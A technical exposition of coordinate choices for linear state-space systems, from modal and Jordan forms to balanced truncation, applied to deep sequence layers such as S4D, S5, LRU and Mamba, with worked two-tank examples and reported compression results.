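In matrix form, A = diag(−1, −2), B = [1; 1] and C = [1 −1]. These are modal coordinates, meaning that each coordinate is a mode. In terms of the original tank variables, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. One second after a pulse, z₁ is 0.368 and z₂ is 0.135, and their difference is 0.233, the same output as before.

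If the columns of an invertible matrix V are eigenvectors of A, and T = V⁻¹, then TAT⁻¹ is the diagonal matrix Λ of eigenvalues.

### Decay and oscillation

A mode is a weighted sum of all past inputs, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. Its time constant is how long an input's weight takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial value. For a real pole −a this is 1/a, so the tanks' modes have time constants of 1 second and 0.5 seconds. In discrete time the weight shrinks by the factor |λ| at every step, so with λ = 0.99 it takes about 100 steps to fall to 37%.

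Suppose the input to such a mode is +1 at an opening quotation mark, −1 at a closing one, and 0 otherwise. The mode jumps to 1 when a quotation opens and has decayed to 0.61 after 50 steps. If the quotation closes there, the mode drops to −0.39 and then decays toward 0. A researcher could use its sign to determine whether the quotation is open, but only until the next quotation begins, because the value left over from the first shifts the starting point.

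Complex poles produce oscillation. In a real system they come in conjugate pairs, such as −½ ± πi, and so do their modes. The mode for −½ + πi is a complex number that circles the origin once every 2 seconds, and its magnitude shrinks to 37% of its previous value with each turn. The pair contributes 2|r|e^(−t/2) cos(πt + φ) to the impulse response, where φ is the angle of r. The mode tracks the strength and phase of one frequency in the recent input. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced S4D, including a variant whose poles start at −½ + πni for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pole −½ + πi is the n = 1 case. The S4D layer stores one mode from each pair and doubles the real part of its contribution.

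In discrete time, a mode may not oscillate at its stored frequency. If the layer holds its input constant during a step of length Δ, a continuous pole λ becomes e^(λΔ), which stays the same when 2πi/Δ is added to λ. With Δ = 0.1, the poles −½ and −½ + 20πi both become 0.951, so a mode stored as a fast oscillation behaves as a plain decay. Bonassi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Structured state-space models are deep Wiener models*, point out that the standard initializations of S4, S4D and S5 do not in general keep frequencies below the limit π/Δ, and that the literature on these layers usually overlooks this problem.

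### The freedom that remains

Suppose a change of coordinates T leaves the diagonal matrix Λ as it is. Then TΛ = ΛT, and comparing the entries in row i and column j gives

tᵢⱼ(λⱼ − λᵢ) = 0.

When the poles are distinct, T must therefore be diagonal if the modes stay in the same order. The only other way to keep A diagonal is to reorder the modes. Only n of the original n² degrees of freedom remain, one nonzero scale factor for each mode. The modes can also be listed in n! orders, but sorting the poles by decay rate and then by frequency fixes the order.

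Multiplying a modal coordinate z by a scale factor t also multiplies b, the mode's entries in B, by t and divides c, its entries in C, by t. For a complex mode, t may also be complex, so it can rotate the mode as well as stretch it. The conjugate mode is then scaled by the conjugate of t. With t = i, the new real part is the old imaginary part with its sign reversed. A feature that appears in the real part of a complex mode could therefore appear in the imaginary part in an equivalent layer.

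There are several reasonable ways to fix the scale, such as setting every b to 1 or giving all modes the same variance under white noise. Numerical software usually returns eigenvectors of length 1, which makes the scale depend on the starting coordinates. The results for the tanks, with signs chosen so that b is positive, are as follows.

| How the scale is fixed | b | c | State one second after a pulse | Variances under white noise |
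|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights of 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.368, 0.135 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Equal variances | 1.414, 2 | 0.707, −0.5 | 0.520, 0.271 | 1, 1 |
| Unit eigenvectors, from series coordinates x | 1.414, 1 | 0.707, −1 | 0.520, 0.135 | 1, 0.25 |
| Unit eigenvectors, from the coordinates x′ | 3.606, 2.236 | 0.277, −0.447 | 1.327, 0.303 | 6.5, 1.25 |

The size of a modal state therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale.

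### The product of b and c

In every row of the table, the product bc is 1 for the slow mode and −1 for the fast one. This product is the mode's residue from the partial fractions, and it does not depend on the scale factor t, since (tb)(c/t) = bc. The mode's current contribution to the output, cz, does not depend on t either, because z is multiplied by t and c is divided by it. One second after the pulse, the slow mode contributes 0.368 and the fast mode −0.135 under any of the conventions.

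Setting a mode to zero is also the same intervention at every scale, because zero times any factor is zero. If we set the fast mode to zero at that moment, the output rises from 0.233 to 0.368 in all four rows. A researcher working in modal coordinates can therefore report the effect of zeroing a mode without giving the scale, but she must give it when reporting a threshold such as "the mode exceeds 0.5".

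Even the residue does not measure a mode's importance by itself, because it leaves out how long the mode lasts. The tanks' modes have residues of equal size, but under a constant input of 1 their contributions settle at 1 and −0.5.

DSS (Diagonal State Space), the earlier layer on which S4D builds, stores only the product of b and c. In *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022) proved that a diagonal system with every b equal to 1 can reproduce the impulse response of any system whose A is diagonalizable, apart from a few exceptional eigenvalues. The impulse response depends on b and c only through their product, so one can set each b to 1 and multiply its old value into c. S4D starts from b = 1 but usually trains b and c separately. Training them separately adds nothing to what the layer can compute, yet in the ablations by Gu and colleagues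 it raised accuracy slightly, from 84.8% to 85.4% on images read pixel by pixel and from 89.6% to 90.3% on speech. The redundant scale evidently affects training, and it leaves the trained modes with whatever scales the optimizer reached.

In S5, each mode has a row of input weights and a column of output weights. One scale factor per mode is still free, but the matrix formed by multiplying the column by the row is invariant. The proportions within the row are also invariant, so the mixture of inputs that drives a mode is well defined. *Let SSMs be ConvNets* (Pei, 2025) removes more of this freedom. In the simplest version of its layers, each mode has a single real weight in place of bc, and the layer keeps only the real part of each mode. This also fixes the phase, because every mode's impulse response must be a damped cosine that starts at its peak.

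Another layer, the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), starts training with a scale based on variance. A discrete mode with b = 1 has variance 1/(1 − |λ|²) under white noise of unit variance, which is 1.3 for |λ| = 0.5 and 50 for |λ| = 0.99. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that without a correction, long-lived modes made the training loss blow up from the start. They multiply each mode's input by a factor γ that starts at √(1 − |λ|²), which gives all modes the same expected size if their input weights are comparable. But γ is then trained, and real inputs are not white noise, so the modes in a trained LRU may no longer share a common scale.

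### Poles that nearly coincide

The partial fractions go wrong when two poles are close together. Let the second tank leak at rate 1 + ε instead of 2. Then

1/((s + 1)(s + 1 + ε)) = (1/ε) · [1/(s + 1) − 1/(s + 1 + ε)],

and the residues are 1/ε and −1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the two modes start at contributions of 100 and −100 after a unit pulse, yet the output never exceeds 0.366. At that peak, about one second after the pulse, the modes contribute 36.97 and −36.60. Emptying the second mode would make the output a hundred times too large. An error of 1% in the first residue would double the peak.

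In the series coordinates, by contrast, a small change in the leak rate changes one entry of A by the same small amount, and all the other entries remain 0, 1 or −1. The modal description produces enormous modes even though no tank ever holds more than one unit after the pulse.

Adding layers is one way to avoid the large weights. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models* that if a single diagonal layer needs input and output weights as large as M, a stack of l narrower diagonal layers can produce the same outputs with weights no larger than 2M^(2/(l+1)). For M = 1,000 and five layers, the bound is 20. For two tanks with nearly equal leaks, the reduction is much greater, because each tank can have its own layer, with weights of 1. However, the theorem applies only to stacks without nonlinearities between the layers,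 and real networks have them.

At ε = 0 the diagonal form ceases to exist. Two separate tanks with the same leak and the same inflow always hold the same amount, so no weighted difference between them can produce the required response te⁻ᵗ. The nearest substitute is the Jordan form, in which a repeated eigenvalue may have ones just above it:

A = [−1 1; 0 −1],  B = [0; 1],  C = [1 0].

This 2 × 2 matrix is a Jordan block and describes two identical tanks in series, numbered from the outlet. Every square matrix has a Jordan form, which is unique up to the order of its blocks, but the coordinates are less unique than in the diagonal case. The matrices T that preserve this block have the form [p q; 0 p], so we can rescale both coordinates by p and also add any multiple of the second to the first.

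The Jordan form is discontinuous, as the same tanks show. The matrix [−1 1; 0 −1 − ε] has the Jordan form diag(−1, −1 − ε) for every nonzero ε, but the entry above the diagonal jumps from 0 to 1 when ε reaches zero. As with Wilkinson's polynomial, a tiny error can also turn decays into oscillations. Lowering the constant term of s² + 2s + 1 to 0.9999 gives two decays, at rates 0.99 and 1.01, with residues of ±50. Raising it to 1.0001 gives an oscillating pair, −1 ± 0.01i, with a period of 628 seconds. Both systems' impulse responses differ from te⁻ᵗ by less than 0.00003 at all times.

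A computer cannot reliably find the Jordan form of a matrix known only approximately, because rounding replaces the matrix with a neighbour, and almost every neighbour of a Jordan block is diagonalizable. The program needs a threshold for how close two computed eigenvalues must be to count as one, and the coordinates depend on that threshold. The standard reference, *Ill-Conditioned Eigensystems and the Computation of the Jordan Canonical Form* (Golub and Wilkinson, 1976), proposes an algorithm that relies on a tolerance chosen by the user. *Computing the Jordan Structure of an Eigenvalue* adds that this algorithm lacks backward stability, the guarantee that the computed answer is exactly right for some matrix within rounding error of the given one. Later algorithms have this guarantee, but the difficulty remains because that nearby matrix may have a different Jordan form.

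### Why deep layers use diagonal matrices

Despite this weakness, DSS, S4D, S5 and LRU all use a diagonal A. The mathematical justification is that almost every matrix is diagonalizable over the complex numbers. A matrix can fail to be diagonalizable only if two of its eigenvalues coincide, which requires its entries to satisfy a particular polynomial equation. A matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfies that equation with probability zero, and a tiny change can make any non-diagonalizable matrix diagonalizable. Complex numbers are necessary because some real matrices, such as the rotation matrix [0 1; −1 0] with eigenvalues i and −i, cannot be made diagonal by a real change of coordinates. *Online learning of long-range dependencies (2023)* concludes from the diagonalizability of almost every matrix that the LRU is functionally equivalent to a linear layer with an unrestricted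 A.

The equivalence is algebraically exact, but it doesn't limit the size of the weights, as the tanks with ε = 0.01 show. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the diagonal system's parameters can be much larger than the original's, and give HiPPO-LegS, the matrix from which S4 starts training, as an example. Gu and colleagues warn that their density result ignores numerical precision and doesn't guarantee that a diagonal layer trains well.

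The practical reason for using a diagonal matrix A was to reduce computation. To train on a whole sequence at once, DSS and S4D compute the layer's impulse response, which involves the powers A, A², A³ and so on. When A is diagonal, this only requires taking powers of its n diagonal entries. Gupta and colleagues present DSS as a simpler replacement for S4, whose algorithm is hard to understand and implement, and Gu and colleagues compute S4D's impulse response in two lines of code.

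Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, write that the diagonal form of S5 is "motivated by the desire to use efficient parallel scans". A parallel scan repeatedly merges neighbouring time steps in pairs, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Each merge multiplies two state matrices. With 64 states, that takes about 262,000 multiplications for unrestricted matrices and 64 for diagonal ones.

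For the LRU, Orvieto and colleagues report that on the image task a diagonal linear network trained about eight times as fast as an unrestricted network with a nonlinear recurrence. Companion layers such as RTF get their impulse responses from fast Fourier transforms without diagonalizing anything, so *RotRNN (2024)* overstates the case when it calls the diagonal form necessary for computing matrix powers quickly.

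The diagonal form also trained better, which Orvieto and colleagues had not expected. Replacing an unrestricted linear recurrence with a complex diagonal one raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.5% on images and from 50.4% to 58.8% on ListOps, a task about nested lists of operations. The two kinds of layer had matching initial eigenvalue distributions and can represent practically the same functions, so the most likely explanation is that training depends on the coordinates in which a layer stores its parameters. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates, because the diagonal network also had complex input and output weights.

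Gu and colleagues call the formula for S4D's impulse response "interpretable", and Orvieto and colleagues use the same word for their framework for initializing and training recurrent networks. Neither group uses the word to describe what a single trained mode represents. The modes are also independent only in how they evolve. They can still be correlated, because they can all receive the same input. When that input is white noise, the tanks' two modes have a correlation of 0.94.

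Gupta and colleagues examined the impulse responses and poles of trained DSS layers, but not individual states. On the image task, 95% of the impulse responses reached their largest absolute value within the first 66 steps. On Path-X, where the model must trace a path through an image of 16,384 pixels, 95% did so within 1,269 steps. The poles all started with a real part of −0.5 and spread out during training, and modes that decayed faster tended to oscillate faster. These findings do not depend on how the modes are ordered or scaled.

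## What do balanced coordinates mean, and what do they depend on?

The two modes of the tanks evolve independently, but under white noise they have a correlation of 0.94, and the modal form does not rank them. Balanced coordinates are uncorrelated under white noise and ordered by importance, but they affect each other's evolution. Importance here is a precise measure that combines how easily the input moves a direction of the state with how strongly that direction shows in the output.

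### Two energies

The two Gramians, P and Q, measure these two things. They are integrals over all time, but nobody needs to integrate to find them. Differentiating the expression inside the integral for P, eᴬᵗBBᵀ(eᴬᵗ)ᵀ, gives A times that expression plus the expression times Aᵀ. Integrating both sides then gives an equation for P, and the same steps work for Q:

AP + PAᵀ + BBᵀ = 0,  AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0.

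These are called Lyapunov equations, and they are linear in the unknown entries of P and Q. In discrete time the first becomes APAᵀ − P + BBᵀ = 0. For a diagonal A with real poles, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, give the solution directly: divide entry (i, j) of BBᵀ by 1 − λᵢλⱼ. (Complex poles need a complex conjugate on the second factor.)

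For the two tanks in series coordinates, the solutions are

P = [1/2 1/6; 1/6 1/12],  Q = [1/12 1/12; 1/12 1/4].

Both matrices describe energies, where the energy of a signal is the integral of its square. If the system starts in state w and receives no input, the energy of its output is wᵀQw. One unit in the second tank produces an output energy of 1/4, while one unit in the first produces only 1/12 because the water reaches the second tank gradually and drains from it twice as fast.

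P determines the minimum input energy needed to reach a state, which is wᵀP⁻¹w for a system going from rest to w. Farhat's Stanford lecture slides, *Balanced Truncation (BT)*, give an input that reaches w, Bᵀ(eᴬ⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾)ᵀP⁻¹w, where the T in the exponent is the arrival time and P is the integral up to that time. Putting one unit in the first tank and none in the second takes an energy of 6. Putting one unit in the second and none in the first takes 36, because the input has to fill the first tank and then pump it empty again.

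So the first tank is easier to reach, while the second is easier to observe. Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, point out that P and Q generally have different eigenvectors, so the original Gramians do not determine which directions are safe to ignore. Using P alone amounts to a principal component analysis of recorded states, and Farhat warns that this can discard directions that the output depends on.

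### The balancing algorithm

The way out is to choose coordinates in which the two Gramians are the same diagonal matrix Σ. Farhat's recommended procedure has four steps.

1. Solve the Lyapunov equations for P and Q.
2. Factor both, as P = LLᵀ and Q = MMᵀ. The Cholesky factorization does this with triangular L and M.
3. Take the singular value decomposition LᵀM = WΣZᵀ, where W and Z are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with its entries in decreasing order.
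4. Set T = Σ^(−1/2)ZᵀMᵀ, whose inverse is T⁻¹ = LWΣ^(−1/2).

The new controllability Gramian is TPTᵀ. Substituting LLᵀ for P and WΣZᵀ for LᵀM reduces it to Σ. The same substitution reduces the new observability Gramian to Σ, whose diagonal entries are the Hankel singular values. A textbook formula gives the same T by inverting L, but Farhat advises against it because the inversion can be numerically unstable.

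For the tanks, LᵀM = [0.272 0.096; 0.048 0.068], and its singular values are 0.297 and 0.047. The transformation is T = [0.492 0.769; 0.492 −1.262], so the first balanced coordinate is a weighted sum of the two tanks' contents and the second is a weighted difference. The system becomes

A = [−0.409 0.970; −0.970 −2.591],  B = [0.492; 0.492],  C = [0.492 −0.492].

Both coordinates receive the input with weight 0.492 and reach the output with a weight of the same magnitude. They fade at different rates because the first has a coefficient of −0.409 on itself and the second has −2.591. Each Hankel singular value is 0.492² divided by twice the magnitude of the corresponding coefficient. The two coordinates also drive each other, through the entries 0.970 and −0.970, which were zero in modal coordinates.

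Because of this coupling, a balanced coordinate that is set to zero generally doesn't stay there. One second after a pulse, for example, the balanced state is (0.360, −0.112). Setting the second coordinate to zero lowers the output from 0.233 to 0.177, but the first coordinate immediately starts to drive the second away from zero again. A mode set to zero, by contrast, stays at zero until new input arrives.

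In these coordinates, reaching the state (1, 0) takes an input energy of 1/0.297 = 3.4 and then yields an output energy of 0.297. Reaching (0, 1) takes 21.4 and yields 0.047. The ratio of output to input energy is the square of the Hankel singular value, which is 0.088 for the first coordinate and 0.002 for the second. Farhat also characterizes balancing as minimizing the sum of the diagonal entries of both Gramians over all changes of coordinates. That sum is 0.917 in the series coordinates, 2.833 in the coordinates x′ used earlier and 0.687 in the balanced ones.

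### Moore's reason for a ranking

Balancing entered control theory as a response to a weakness in Kalman's decomposition, which classifies parts of the state only by whether the input can reach them and whether the output depends on them. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, objected that an arbitrarily small change to a model can change the dimensions of the controllable and unobservable subspaces, which causes trouble for textbook algorithms that compute minimal realizations.

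In the misplaced-meter example from the first section, one state is enough when the meter reads only the first tank. If the meter also picks up a thousandth of the second tank's content, the observability matrix has full rank and the minimal realization needs two states. The Hankel singular values barely change, with the smaller one rising from 0 to 0.000028 and the larger staying at 0.500.

Moore recast the theory in terms of the system's responses to injected test signals. He analysed those responses with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of signals varies most, and computed the components using the singular value decomposition. This led to coordinates he called "internally balanced". For a stable system, they give usable approximations of Kalman's subspaces for the usual reduction procedure. An engineer then has to choose a threshold, but a tiny measurement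 error no longer determines the result.

### How much error truncation causes

To shrink a balanced system from n states to r, keep the first r coordinates and delete the rest from A, B and C. This is balanced truncation. The reduced system stays stable as long as no Hankel singular value appears on both sides of the cut, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, prove. Its output error, measured as the largest possible ratio of error size to input size (each the square root of an energy), is at most

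2(σᵣ₊₁ + … + σₙ).

Farhat's version is slightly sharper because it counts repeated values only once. Ezoe and Sato add a lower bound of σᵣ₊₁ on the error.

Keeping only one balanced coordinate of the two-tank system gives the transfer function 0.243/(s + 0.409). Under a constant input of 1, the true output settles at 0.500 and the reduced one at 0.594. The error of 0.094 is exactly twice the discarded Hankel singular value, so this system reaches the error bound. Deleting the fast mode instead would give 1/(s + 1), which settles at 1 and is off by 0.5. The balanced approximation is more accurate but harder to interpret, because its pole at −0.409 is not the pole of either tank.

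Other realizations also rank directions. The thesis *A geometric analysis of model reduction of linear systems* (1989) treats the balanced form and the Jordan form as two of several that display the "most" and "least" controllable or observable parts of a system, each according to its own measure. Among these, the balanced ranking has a particularly good error bound.

### How unique the coordinates are

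Suppose a transformation T keeps a balanced system balanced. Then TΣTᵀ = Σ and (T⁻¹)ᵀΣT⁻¹ = Σ. Multiplying the two equations gives TΣ²T⁻¹ = Σ², so T commutes with Σ². If the Hankel singular values are all different, T must be diagonal, by the same argument as for distinct poles. Each diagonal entry t must also satisfy t²σ = σ, so t is 1 or −1.

In this case, balanced coordinates are therefore unique up to the sign of each coordinate, whereas modal coordinates still have a free scale factor per mode. If the state is complex, as in most diagonal layers, each balanced coordinate has a free phase instead of a free sign. For a system with one input, requiring every entry of B to be positive fixes the signs.

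When several Hankel singular values are equal, any rotation or reflection among their coordinates keeps the system balanced. Dahleh and colleagues build the balancing transformation T from an orthogonal matrix of eigenvectors, and the same freedom appears there because a repeated eigenvalue determines the space its eigenvectors span but not the eigenvectors themselves.

Hankel singular values are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal values cause almost as much trouble, because a small error can then rotate the balanced coordinates by a large angle. For example, if two separate tanks both leak at rate 1, and each has its own inlet and an accurate meter, both Hankel singular values are 0.5. If the first meter reads 1% too high, the balanced coordinates are the levels of the two tanks. If instead each meter picks up 1% of the other tank's level, the balanced coordinates are the sum and difference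 of the levels, which are rotated 45 degrees from the first case.

### What the coordinates depend on

Balanced coordinates are attractive mainly because they do not depend on the system's original coordinates, but they do depend on three other things.

One thing balanced coordinates depend on is the assumed input. P is the state's covariance when the input is white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. Text, speech and the activations inside a network are very different from white noise. If the tanks' input drifts slowly, with a correlation time of 10 seconds, the two tanks rise and fall almost together. Repeating the balancing with the state covariance for this input in place of P raises the ratio between the two diagonal values from 6 to 31. A direction that looks moderately important under white noise may matter very little on the data the layer actually receives, or the reverse.

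Balanced coordinates also depend on the choice of units. With a single input and a single output, changing units multiplies all the Hankel singular values by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but the coordinates change size. Measuring the output in units a hundred times smaller, for instance, multiplies every balanced coordinate by 10. With several inputs or outputs, the order itself can change. Suppose two separate tanks, each with its own inlet and meter, leak at rates 1 and 2. When both meters read in litres, the Hankel singular values are 0.5 and 0.25, so the slow tank comes first. If the fast tank's meter reads in decilitres instead, the values become 0.5 and 2.5, and the fast tank comes first.

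A layer such as S5 has many inputs and outputs, and the "units" are the scales of its channels. If a trained gain multiplies a channel just before it enters B, doubling the gain and halving the matching column of B changes the balanced coordinates but not what the network computes.

Third, balanced coordinates depend on how the rest of the network reads the state, because Q involves the readout matrix C, although P involves only A and B. If the meter on the two tanks in series reads their total content, x₁ + x₂, instead of x₂ alone, the inflow, the leaks and the water in each tank stay the same. But the first balanced coordinate changes from 0.492x₁ + 0.769x₂ to 1.077x₁ + 0.511x₂, and its value one second after a pulse changes from 0.360 to 0.515.

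The same would happen in a neural network if someone froze A and B and retrained only C. The stored state would be the same as before on any given text, but the balanced coordinates would be different. A researcher who reports that "balanced coordinate 3 tracks open quotations" is therefore making a claim about the state and the readout together. Such a claim can be reasonable if she is studying what the layer passes on, but it is a poor fit for studying what the layer stores.

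### Cutting trained layers

Researchers have so far used balancing in trained time-invariant layers mainly for compression. Ezoe and Sato trained a network of four DSS layers to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each layer had 16 one-input systems with 128 states each, and the network reached 82.2% accuracy. They then applied balanced truncation, which removes the lowest-ranked states, to every system. Accuracy fell to 50.1% with 64 states left per system and was 50.4% with 8 left, about what guessing would achieve.

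They had expected a large loss because few of the 128 Hankel singular values were small. The error bound also covers only one linear system at a time, so it gives no guarantee about a network in which the errors of many such systems pass through nonlinearities and add up.

When Ezoe and Sato retrained the 8-state network from its truncated parameters, accuracy rose to 84.1%, higher than the original network's. An 8-state network trained from the usual starting values reached 80.7%. Part of the gain comes from the extra training, since the original network also improved, to 83.6%, after a second round of training. Ezoe and Sato say that balanced truncation theory does not predict the recovery and that its cause is unclear.

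No change of coordinates can make slowly decaying Hankel singular values decay faster. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, therefore added the sum of all the Hankel singular values to the training loss, which penalizes every direction that carries energy from input to output. They proved that this sum is differentiable, although the individual values are not where two of them cross. Their layers follow S5's design, but with A made of 2 × 2 scaled rotations, which reduces the computation of the Gramians from order n³ to order n² operations.

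After training, they truncated each layer to keep the same share of its total, so layers could lose different numbers of states. These are the test accuracies after removing 80% of the states.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale images, pixel by pixel | 21.1% | 81.4% | 10% |
| Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | 11.1% | 98.9% | 10% |
| Film reviews | 51.3% | 87.0% | 50% |
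| Path-X | 50.2% | 54.0% | 50% |

The penalty did not help on every task. On Path-X, accuracy was 87.7% after removing 60% of the states but close to chance after removing 80%. On Pathfinder, the shorter version of that task, the penalty barely changed the singular values, and the network was hard to compress with or without it.

Balanced truncation does not always beat simpler methods when a network was trained without the penalty. Schwerdtner and colleagues quote results for LAST, an earlier method that deletes states from S5 layers directly. With 60% of the states removed, accuracy on the film reviews was 88.5% with LAST and 71.5% with balanced truncation without the penalty. The comparison is rough because the two networks were not identical; the one for LAST also processed each review backwards.

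Chahine and colleagues made the cuts during training. They trained six-layer LRU networks on colour images, starting with 384 states per layer, and considered a cut four times during the first tenth of training. Each time, they computed the Hankel singular values and kept the fewest coordinates whose values made up a set share of the total. With that share at 90%, the networks ended with about 93 states per layer and 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for networks that kept all 384. Networks that had 93 states from the start reached only 81.8%. These figures average the best three of five runs. On two other tasks, where small networks already did as well as large ones, the method did not improve accuracy.

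Their most direct test of the ranking used a single LRU layer that classified handwritten digits. They cut it from 256 states to 32 in four steps and varied only which balanced coordinates they removed. Removing those with the smallest Hankel singular values left accuracy close to that of the uncut network. Removing coordinates at random caused visible drops in accuracy, but the network recovered to slightly above the level of one trained with 32 states throughout. When they removed those with the largest values, accuracy fell and did not recover during the remaining 90% of training.

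This is good evidence that the ranking identifies the directions a network's accuracy depends on, at least in a small layer on an easy task. For selective layers, whose matrices change with the input, Chahine and colleagues propose averaging the dynamics over inputs first.

### Contribution to the output is not meaning

None of these experiments tested what a balanced coordinate represents, and there is little reason to expect an individual coordinate to represent anything recognisable. In the tank example, the obvious meaningful quantity is the content of the second tank. It equals 0.492 times the difference between the two balanced coordinates, so neither coordinate alone determines it. Balancing sorts directions by energy, and it mixes physically separate quantities whenever that improves the sorting.

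Energy can also be a poor measure of a signal's importance to the network. Suppose that the researcher's quotation signal adds very little to a layer's output, but the next layer amplifies it to determine whether to close the quotation. The Hankel singular values are computed from the first layer's A, B and C, so they don't reflect this amplification. The signal could therefore lie mostly in the coordinates that balanced truncation removes first.

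All three groups convert the truncated system back to diagonal or modal form before using it, because the fast algorithms need a diagonal A. The trained network never runs in balanced coordinates, so the optimizer cannot align features with them. Anyone studying these coordinates has to compute them afterwards, separately for each checkpoint.

Comparing balanced coordinates across checkpoints therefore requires care. Chahine and colleagues tracked the Hankel singular values through training and found that their order settled early and rarely changed afterwards. They justify the tracking with Weyl's theorem, which limits how far each value can move when the underlying matrix changes slightly, but puts no such limit on the coordinate directions. In the example of the two identical tanks, swapping one 1% meter error for the other moves the singular values by at most 0.005 but rotates the coordinates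 by 45 degrees. The third-ranked coordinate may therefore be a different mixture of the stored states from one checkpoint to the next, even when its singular value changes smoothly.

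## How much freedom to change coordinates is left in a deep state-space layer?

A researcher can compute modal or balanced coordinates for a trained layer, but its native coordinates come from the form in which the designer chose to store its matrices and the values the optimizer found. How far these determine the coordinates varies greatly between architectures.

In Lemma 3.1 of the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues restated, for deep layers, the result that a similarity transformation leaves the output unchanged. They wanted the lemma to speed up computation, because it lets a designer choose the coordinates in which computing with A takes the least time.

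The lemma concerns only the function that a layer computes. For someone reading the state, it also matters whether T preserves the layer's stored form and the course of its training. S4D stores A as a list of its n diagonal entries, so it cannot store an equivalent system if T makes off-diagonal entries of A nonzero. Even if T preserves both the function and the stored form, the original and transformed layers can come to compute different functions once the optimizer starts updating them.

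### Layers with constant matrices

If A is an unrestricted matrix, every invertible T preserves the stored form, and all n² degrees of freedom remain.

S4 stores A as Λ − PQ*, a diagonal matrix minus a rank-one matrix built from vectors P and Q. Reordering and rescaling the coordinates preserve this form, as do some other coordinate changes. For n ≥ 3 states, matrices of this form have 3n − 1 free parameters. B and C add 2n, and the transfer function (leaving out D) fixes 2n, so 3n − 1 degrees of freedom remain. With 64 states that is 191, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted A.

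S4D, S5 and LRU keep only the diagonal part. If the diagonal entries are distinct, T can only reorder and rescale the modes, as shown earlier. DSS in effect sets every entry of B to one, so T can only reorder the modes.

The more elaborate blocks that Pei designed fall between these cases. Each group of modes has its own projection of the inputs, and every mode in the group has an input weight of 1 and its own real output weight. Doubling the projection doubles every state in the group, and halving the group's output weights then restores the original output. This leaves one free scale factor per group instead of one per mode. The relative sizes of modes are therefore well defined within a group but not between groups.

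### One basis for every step

In a selective layer the transition matrix depends on the input, so diagonal coordinates require a single T that diagonalizes every matrix the layer can produce. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, states that such a T exists if and only if each of these matrices is diagonalizable and every two of them commute, meaning A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. This is a classical theorem about sets of matrices, which Rochau applies to all the transitions of a layer over all inputs.

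The condition is necessary because diagonal matrices commute. To see why it is sufficient, suppose that A₁ has distinct eigenvalues and that v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Then

A₁(A₂v) = A₂(A₁v) = λ(A₂v),

so A₂v also lies in the eigenspace of λ and must be a multiple of v. Every eigenvector of A₁ is therefore an eigenvector of A₂. With repeated eigenvalues, one also has to choose a suitable basis within each eigenspace. An infinite set of transitions causes no further difficulty, because at most n² of them span all the others.

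All three versions of Mamba meet the condition, but DeltaNet does not. DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that erases part of what its state holds along a direction k before writing there. Its transitions are I − βkkᵀ, where k has length 1. With β = 1, the direction (1, 0) gives [0 0; 0 1], and the direction at 45 degrees gives [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]. A rotation diagonalizes each matrix separately, but the two do not commute, since their product is [0 0; −0.5 0.5] in one order and [0 −0.5; 0 0.5] in the other. Because the eigenvectors change from token to token, the layer has no fixed set of modes.

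Rochau finds the same obstruction in Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct and RWKV-7 for all but special choices of weights. The obstruction is robust, because two matrices that don't commute still don't after a small enough change. Failure to be diagonalizable is less robust. For example, H3, an early state-space layer for language, contains a constant shift matrix with no basis of eigenvectors, but an arbitrarily small change would give it one.

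When a common basis exists, the earlier equation tᵢⱼ(λⱼ − λᵢ) = 0 determines how much freedom remains in choosing it, but the equation must now hold at every step and for every input. Two coordinates can therefore mix only if their decay factors are always equal, which is rare in Mamba-1 and always true in Mamba-2.

### Mamba-1 and Mamba-2

In Mamba-1, each channel has its own small system with a diagonal A. If the diagonal entries are distinct, a T that keeps A diagonal can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. All channels share the input vector Bₜ and output vector Cₜ at step t, so the reordering and rescaling must be the same in every channel to keep the layer in its stored form.

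In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) write Mamba-1's Bₜ and Cₜ as linear projections of the layer's convolved input, with no nonlinearity after the projection. Multiplying row 7 of the projection for Bₜ by a factor α and dividing row 7 of the projection for Cₜ by α therefore rescales coordinate 7 by α. A layer with 16 states per channel has 16 free scale factors, however many channels it has.

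Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads. The state of a head with P channels is a matrix Hₜ with P rows and n columns, where n is usually 64 or 128, and its core equations are

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + xₜBₜᵀ,  yₜ = HₜCₜ.

Here xₜ holds the P channel inputs, and the decay aₜ is a single number for the whole head. Because a number commutes with every matrix, replacing Hₜ by HₜM, Bₜ by MᵀBₜ and Cₜ by M⁻¹Cₜ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible M. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, use this property to move trained Mamba-2 states into approximately balanced coordinates.

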